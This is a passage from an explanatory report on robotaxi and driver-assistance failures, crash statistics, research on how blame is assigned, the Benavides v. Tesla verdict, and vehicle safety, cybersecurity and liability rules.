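City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the roads, and Waymo complied, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had kept the service running partly so that passengers could finish their trips.

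### Why remote assistance saturates

One remote worker can serve several cars because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose a worker receives 30 one-minute requests in an hour. If a request arrives every two minutes, no car waits, and the worker is idle half the time. If all 30 arrive together, the workload is the same, but the average wait is 14.5 minutes and the last car waits 29 minutes.

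A large fleet is even easier to staff when its cars send requests independently. If 800 cars each send one request an hour at random moments, about 13 workers are busy on average, and the number rarely differs much from that, so a team of 25 would almost always be enough. But in a blackout every car meets dark signals, so the requests are no longer independent and this calculation doesn't apply.

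The hearing revealed that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. As an illustration, suppose that all 70 help the 800 cars in the blackout, that each request takes one minute, and that each car drives for five minutes before it needs help again. The workers can release at most 70 cars a minute, so at most $70 \times 5 = 350$ cars are moving at any time. Another 70 are with a worker. The number left waiting is

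$$800 - 350 - 70 = 380$$

and each of them waits for about $380/70 \approx 5.4$ minutes. Nearly half the fleet is therefore standing in the road without anyone attending to it, although no car has broken down.

Longer requests make the queue much worse. If each takes two minutes, the team releases only 35 cars a minute. Then 175 cars are moving, 555 are waiting, and the average wait is about 16 minutes. Requests could easily take longer in a real traffic jam. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker handling one car may not be able to free it until a colleague has moved another.

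The operator could hire more people. In the one-minute example, it would need about 133 workers on duty to prevent a lasting queue, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The operator could also make the cars request help less often. If each car drove for 20 minutes between requests, the fleet would send about 38 requests a minute, which 70 workers could handle.

Waymo has mainly taken the second approach. It says it is updating its cars with information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks that the company originally added out of caution. If the software misjudges a dark junction, a worker is now less likely to see the error before the car moves.

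At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how many cars it has per remote worker. Its fleet has since grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to GSMinfo, which summarises an investigation by Fast Company. GSMinfo also cites an estimate by the engineer Missy Cummings that a typical blockage takes about 20 minutes to clear.

### Closed roads and a trapped passenger

Remote assistance can fail even with no queue, because a car that does not recognise a problem will not send a request. In 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could drive into closed roads and construction zones. Fakti.bg reports that several cars in Phoenix drove around barriers into closed stretches of highway, and that seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones. The software apparently prioritised avoiding nearby hazards and failed to recognise that the road was closed. The recall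 covered Waymo's fifth-generation system but not its newer vans.

Engadget lists other recent recalls of the same kind. Waymo recalled cars after several had driven into flooded streets. Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency. In both cases the cars kept going when they should have stopped or turned away, the opposite of what happened in Wuhan and San Francisco.

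A robotaxi can also behave as designed and still leave its passengers in danger. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows and shouted at the passengers for about six minutes, according to SFist's summary of a New York Times report. The car did not move while he stood so close, and drove off when he moved far enough away. During the attack, Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not take control of the car remotely.

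Fulop said passengers deserve more safety than that, and he stopped using Waymo at night. Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, was in Los Angeles when five people on electric bikes surrounded his car and tried to open its doors. He felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked or told him to hand over his wallet. The car's cameras were also recording.

### What a steering wheel would have changed

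The Waymo cars in the blackout had steering wheels because they were converted Jaguars, but passengers were not allowed to use them. A wheel helps only if the operator lets a suitable person use it. The table shows what such a person could have done, and what else the same permission would have allowed.

| Event | What a person at the wheel could have done | New error or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan stoppage | Moved the car out of a fast lane, if the steering and motor still worked | A drunk or unlicensed passenger pulls out into fast traffic |
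| San Francisco blackout | Treated the dark signal as a four-way stop and gone ahead | An impatient passenger drives on when the car was right to wait |
| Closed roads | Noticed the barriers and turned away | A passenger drives past the barriers to save time |
| Assault | Driven away from the attacker | The car hits the attacker or a bystander, or the attacker gets in and takes the wheel |

The wheel would have helped most in the blackout, when the cars worked and the task was one ordinary drivers perform without help. It would have helped less with the closed-road errors if the passenger was in the back seat looking at a phone. The Autopilot crashes show that even people in the driver's seat can miss a hazard that has been in view for ten seconds.

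The risk of misuse depends on the number of rides. According to GSMinfo, Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. If passengers grabbed the wheel needlessly on one ride in 10,000, it would happen about 50 times a week. If 1% of those grabs caused a crash, there would be about one crash every two weeks, while the benefit would be more control during an occasional emergency. Both rates are assumptions, but they show why an operator might reasonably keep passengers away from the controls.

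Controls for trained staff have a better balance of benefits and risks. A worker or firefighter can drive a stranded Jaguar away, whereas a car with no steering wheel needs a tow truck or some form of remote driving. Most robotaxis have a stop button, but it would not have solved three of these four problems because the car had already stopped. It might have helped on the closed roads if a passenger had noticed in time.

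### Comparing crash rates

These events don't show whether robotaxis are more or less dangerous than human drivers overall. Crash rates are better evidence, and they mostly favour Waymo. Engadget cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, in which Waymo's cars had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in 2025. Waymo's own figures show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and at the blackout hearing the company gave a figure of 88% for San Francisco. Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers while Tesla was introducing them in Austin.

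Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is only fair if both faced similar conditions. Robotaxis drive in chosen cities and can suspend service in bad weather, while national figures for human drivers include icy country roads and old cars with worn tyres. The counts also have to include the same kinds of crashes. People often settle a minor bump without telling the police, whereas a robotaxi's sensors record it and, in the US, its operator must report many crashes. Underreporting by human drivers therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. It affects serious-injury crashes less, since people rarely hide them.

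Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, and in December 2025 Waymo put its driverless experience at more than 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the national average, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, would have a chance of

$$e^{-1.2} \approx 30\%$$

of covering 100 million miles without a single death. Even a perfect record over that distance would therefore be weak evidence about fatal crashes.

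Crash rates also leave out harm without a collision, such as the 40-minute delay to the ambulance. They average over ordinary days, when failures are mostly unrelated, so a fleet could have an excellent record for years and still have all its cars stop at the same time, or have every car make the same error after a bad update.

For driver assistance, crash rates reflect the performance of both the automation and the person supervising it. The data can also be incomplete. Tesla largely receives automatic crash reports only when an airbag or a similar protective device deploys, and NHTSA found that an airbag deploys in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile connection can also prevent a severe crash from being reported. The agency therefore declined to rely on a simple comparison of crash rates between Tesla and other makers, and also examined how each crash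 happened.

### Rescues that leave no trace

When a driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, no crash report records the automation's error. California has long required companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving. Disengagement counts don't reliably measure the missing errors, because people disengage for many reasons. A supervisor may take over to avoid a truck, because a junction looks awkward, or because the test is finished.

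Consider two systems that drive the same distance, with invented numbers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the automation | 100 | 10 |
| Errors that the driver corrects in time | 95 | 5 |
| Crashes | 5 | 5 |
| Routine or needless disengagements | 905 | 995 |
| Total disengagements | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both systems have 5 crashes and 1,000 disengagements, so their published records would look identical. But System A's automation makes ten times as many dangerous errors as System B's. Drivers correct 95% of these errors in System A and 50% in System B, so removing the driver would be far more dangerous in System A.

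A company could also lower its disengagement count by telling its supervisors to wait longer before taking over, but this would increase the risk. A cautious company that encouraged early takeovers would look worse than its competitors.

To count how often drivers actually prevented a crash, engineers would have to examine each disengagement and estimate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. They could feed the recorded sensor data back into the driving software and let a simulated car continue. This works fairly well when the obstacle is a stationary truck. It is less reliable when other people are involved, because the engineers have to guess how they would have reacted, such as whether a pedestrian would have seen the car coming and jumped back.

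## Who is held responsible: blame studies, court cases and vehicle rules

Even when the records leave the cause of a crash unclear, someone has to pay for the harm, and prosecutors may look for someone to charge. Whether the car has a steering wheel affects who pays and who is charged. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which people blamed the car or its maker if the occupant could not override it. If the occupant could override the car, people held that person about as responsible as someone driving by hand. A driver can therefore be blamed for not overriding the car even when they had little real chance to do so.

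### Blame when driver and car both err

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a monitor that could step in, and each role could be filled by a human or a machine. Cars with a machine driver and a human monitor resembled Teslas on Autopilot.

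In one kind of crash, the primary driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly steered into the pedestrian. People mostly blamed the monitor, and it mattered little whether that was the human or the machine. In the other kind, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, so both erred. The table shows the average ratings for this second kind in the first study (786 participants). The ratings combine blame and causal responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, and come from *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018).

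| Who drives and who monitors | Rating of the primary driver | Rating of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, human monitors | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine drives, machine monitors | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A machine driver received about 10 points less blame when its monitor was human, although it had made the same mistake. Sharing the job with a machine barely reduced the human monitor's blame.

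The effect's size varied a lot between studies. Humans received about 17 points more than machines in each of the first two studies, and 11 more in the fourth, which presented the crashes as newspaper articles. The gap was only 2.6 points in the fifth study, which used similar articles with a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. With a standard error of 0.86, the true gap is probably between about 1 and 4 points. The direction of the effect seems fairly secure, but the best sample suggests that it is small. The third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five, also found a small gap, although the preprint had found none.

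Later work suggests that people are not lenient towards machines in general. *Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, and this did not differ between humans and machines. When people blamed one more, they blamed the other less. In Franklin and colleagues (2021), people blamed automated cars more than human drivers of ordinary cars. Any tendency to blame machines less therefore probably depends on having a human there to share the blame.

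### Drivers who could not have coped

Awad and colleagues did not vary whether the human had a realistic chance to intervene. Beckers and colleagues came closer to testing this with 250 people, each of whom read one of five stories. In every story, the car drove itself well for a long time, met a situation it could not handle and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been watching the road, using the entertainment screen or letting their mind wander.

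Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation, and they rated less aware drivers as less able to take control. But a lower rating for ability did not reduce the blame. The driver received about 65 points more blame than the car and 56 more than the manufacturer. Whether the driver had chosen to look for a podcast or had drifted into thinking about dinner made no significant difference.

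Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because supervising automation for long periods itself causes inattention. But their experiment can't fully distinguish whether participants ignored the driver's ability or thought a distracted driver was at fault for losing it. A cleaner test would keep the driver attentive and vary the time available, such as one second in one story and eight in another. Most participants also had little or no experience of driving such cars.

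### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technical system and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to deal with a confusing situation at short notice, but public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

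A counterargument is that the supervisor accepted the job. Many participants in Beckers and colleagues' study reasoned that the driver chose to use the car and didn't follow the manual's instructions. Someone who agrees to watch the road and then reads the news for several minutes has failed to do something they could have done.

How much blame the driver deserves depends on whether paying attention would have been enough to prevent the crash. In more than half of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, so it is fair to expect some response from the driver. That is much harder to expect when a steering error takes the car out of its lane in 1.3 seconds. Blaming the driver also doesn't clear the manufacturer, which decides how much attention the design demands and can learn how attentive drivers actually are. Even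 if drivers have a duty to pay attention, the manufacturer may also have a duty to design a system that tolerates some inattention.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck two people, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*

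McGee was also pressing the accelerator. Tesla's supporters therefore argue that he had overridden the automation, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three protections, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists:

- a geographic limit that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
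- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Florida courts apply two tests for a defect. They consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under both tests, they judge the product by the technology available when the company made it. The Chamber argues that none of the three protections was standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more phantom braking. Phantom braking is a real drawback, although NHTSA identified no collisions in its inquiry into it.

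In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) confirms that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks the award down into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which exist to punish the company. If the first two sums are Tesla's third of the losses, the jury valued the whole loss at about

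$$\frac{19.5 + 23.1}{0.33} \approx \$129\text{ million}$$

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, as Fortune (2025) reports.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient towards manufacturers when both driver and car err. This jury gave the driver the larger share of the blame but made Tesla pay about four times the settlement offer. One verdict can't show whether the prediction is right, and these jurors had heard far more about the car's design than someone who reads a short story online.

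Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. The plaintiffs replied in September that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley (2026), *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputed the claim that such verdicts deter innovation, arguing that they reward safer products (Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The case was still before the court on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley (2026))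 reported Tesla's latest argument that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash.

### The Tempe supervisor and cars without a driver

After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2020 they charged the car's supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was the only party convicted, although Uber had switched off safeguards in the car.

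This fits Elish's description, though the kind of court also matters. The jury in the Benavides case could divide fault by percentage and make a company pay its share. A criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty, and it can't assign part of the guilt to a company that hasn't been charged. Vasquez was also paid to watch the road, so there is a stronger argument that she had accepted the task than there is for someone who just bought a car.

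No one on board a robotaxi is expected to drive or supervise it, so claims go to the operator, the manufacturer or their insurers. Prosecution is harder because traffic offences are usually written for human drivers. In 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report about the crash, not for the driving.

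Legislators are starting to fill this gap. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, due to take full effect in 2027, an authorised company is responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for it. They lose that protection if they ignore a takeover request for too long. A 2018 British law makes the insurer pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

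### What the rules expect of the human

The UN regulations set technical conditions for approving a vehicle. They also show what a regulator thinks a human can reasonably do, but they don't determine who pays after a crash.

| Rule | Systems covered | What the human must do | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | Level 2 | Supervise at all times | In force since September 2024, and amended since |
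| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorway-like roads | Stay available and answer takeover requests | In force since January 2021, with speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023 |
| New UN rules for automated driving systems | Levels 3 to 5 | Depends on the design, possibly nothing | Draft endorsed by a working party in January 2026, not yet in force |
| China's mandatory standard | Levels 3 and 4 | Be able to override at Level 3 | Takes effect in July 2027 |

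Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver and warn them after they have looked away for about five seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the warnings become stronger, and the car eventually stops. This should help against long lapses of attention, such as those in many of the Autopilot crashes. It does little against a sudden steering error, because the car can leave its lane before the first warning is due.

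Regulation 157 gives the driver more time. After a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop, unless a severe fault requires it to act sooner. Judging by the takeover experiment with 57 drivers, that would be long enough for most people but not the slowest. The driver gets this time only if the car detects that it needs the driver to take over.

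The new UN rules rely less on a list of manoeuvres. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Authorities audit the company, test the vehicle and monitor how it performs in use. The draft was due for a final vote in June 2026. A new UN regulation normally takes effect no sooner than six months after governments are formally notified, so even if the draft passed in June, it would take effect in early 2027.

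The United States does not apply these regulations. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which requires a Level 2 car to monitor its driver. NHTSA acts mainly through crash reporting, investigations and recalls, and states decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers.

### Cybersecurity and software updates

Since July 2024, the European Union has required all new cars to meet UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must first show that it has a working system for managing security risks, from development until the cars leave the road. The approval authority audits this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, reduce them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and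 tests a sample of the protections, with a focus on high risks. After approval, the manufacturer must watch for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year.

Regulation 156 similarly requires the manufacturer to protect updates from tampering, record which software each car runs, and check whether an update changes anything the authority has approved. If an update fails, the car must return to its earlier version or to a safe state.

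Neither regulation sets a pass mark for attacks on perception models, such as a maximum share of adversarial patches that may succeed. Regulation 155 lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including forged satellite-positioning signals and forged messages between vehicles, but it has no separate entries for adversarial patches or poisoned training data. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a patch. Each manufacturer assesses these risks itself, usually with the method in ISO/SAE 21434, so a company that assumes an attentive driver could rate the risk from the same patch much lower than a competitor does.

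The EU's AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to withstand data poisoning and adversarial examples, and to allow human oversight. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that these requirements apply to cars only once the European Commission writes them into vehicle rules. They add that it isn't clear which parts of a car count as a "safety component" under the Act. EU rules for machinery reserve that term for parts the machine could run without, such as an emergency stop, but almost everything that matters for safety in a self-driving car is also necessary for driving.

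China has had its own mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates since January 2026, starting with new vehicle types. The United States has only voluntary federal guidance on general vehicle security, but starting with model year 2027, a binding rule bans certain connected-car and automated-driving software with ties to China or Russia.

### When an attacker causes the error

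Suppose someone lays an adversarial patch on a road, and it makes a Level 2 car leave its lane in 0.9 seconds and hit a cyclist. The driver is watching but cannot react in time. None of the blame experiments or court cases above involved an attacker, so we have to use more general rules to work out who is responsible.

The attacker has committed a crime and owes the cyclist compensation, but the police may never find the attacker, who may also have no money. The driver was legally in charge of the car, so investigators will probably start with the driver. A good defence would be that no reasonable driver could have corrected the error, but the driver first has to show what the error was.

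The cyclist could also sue the manufacturer. In Florida, the cyclist would have to show that the car fell short of what consumers expect, or that a reasonable alternative design existed when the company built it. A cross-check against an independent sensor might qualify as such a design. The manufacturer would reply that a stranger's crime caused the crash. American courts often ask whether such a crime was foreseeable, and each published attack makes it harder for the manufacturer to argue that it wasn't.

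The EU's new product liability directive is clearer. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and counts weak cybersecurity as a possible defect. If a defect and another person's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The cyclist could therefore recover full compensation from the manufacturer even if an attacker laid the patch and the driver reacted too late. But this applies only if the product is defective, and the directive doesn't specify how well a perception model must resist a patch.

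Proving that an attack happened may be the hardest part of assigning responsibility. The recorder that Regulation 157 requires in Level 3 cars stores events such as activation, takeover requests and driver overrides, but it doesn't have to store camera images or the model's output. After a silent failure, the record would show that the automation was on and reported no fault, and that the driver did not intervene. Unless someone finds the patch before rain or traffic removes it, there may be no evidence of any failure other than the driver's.
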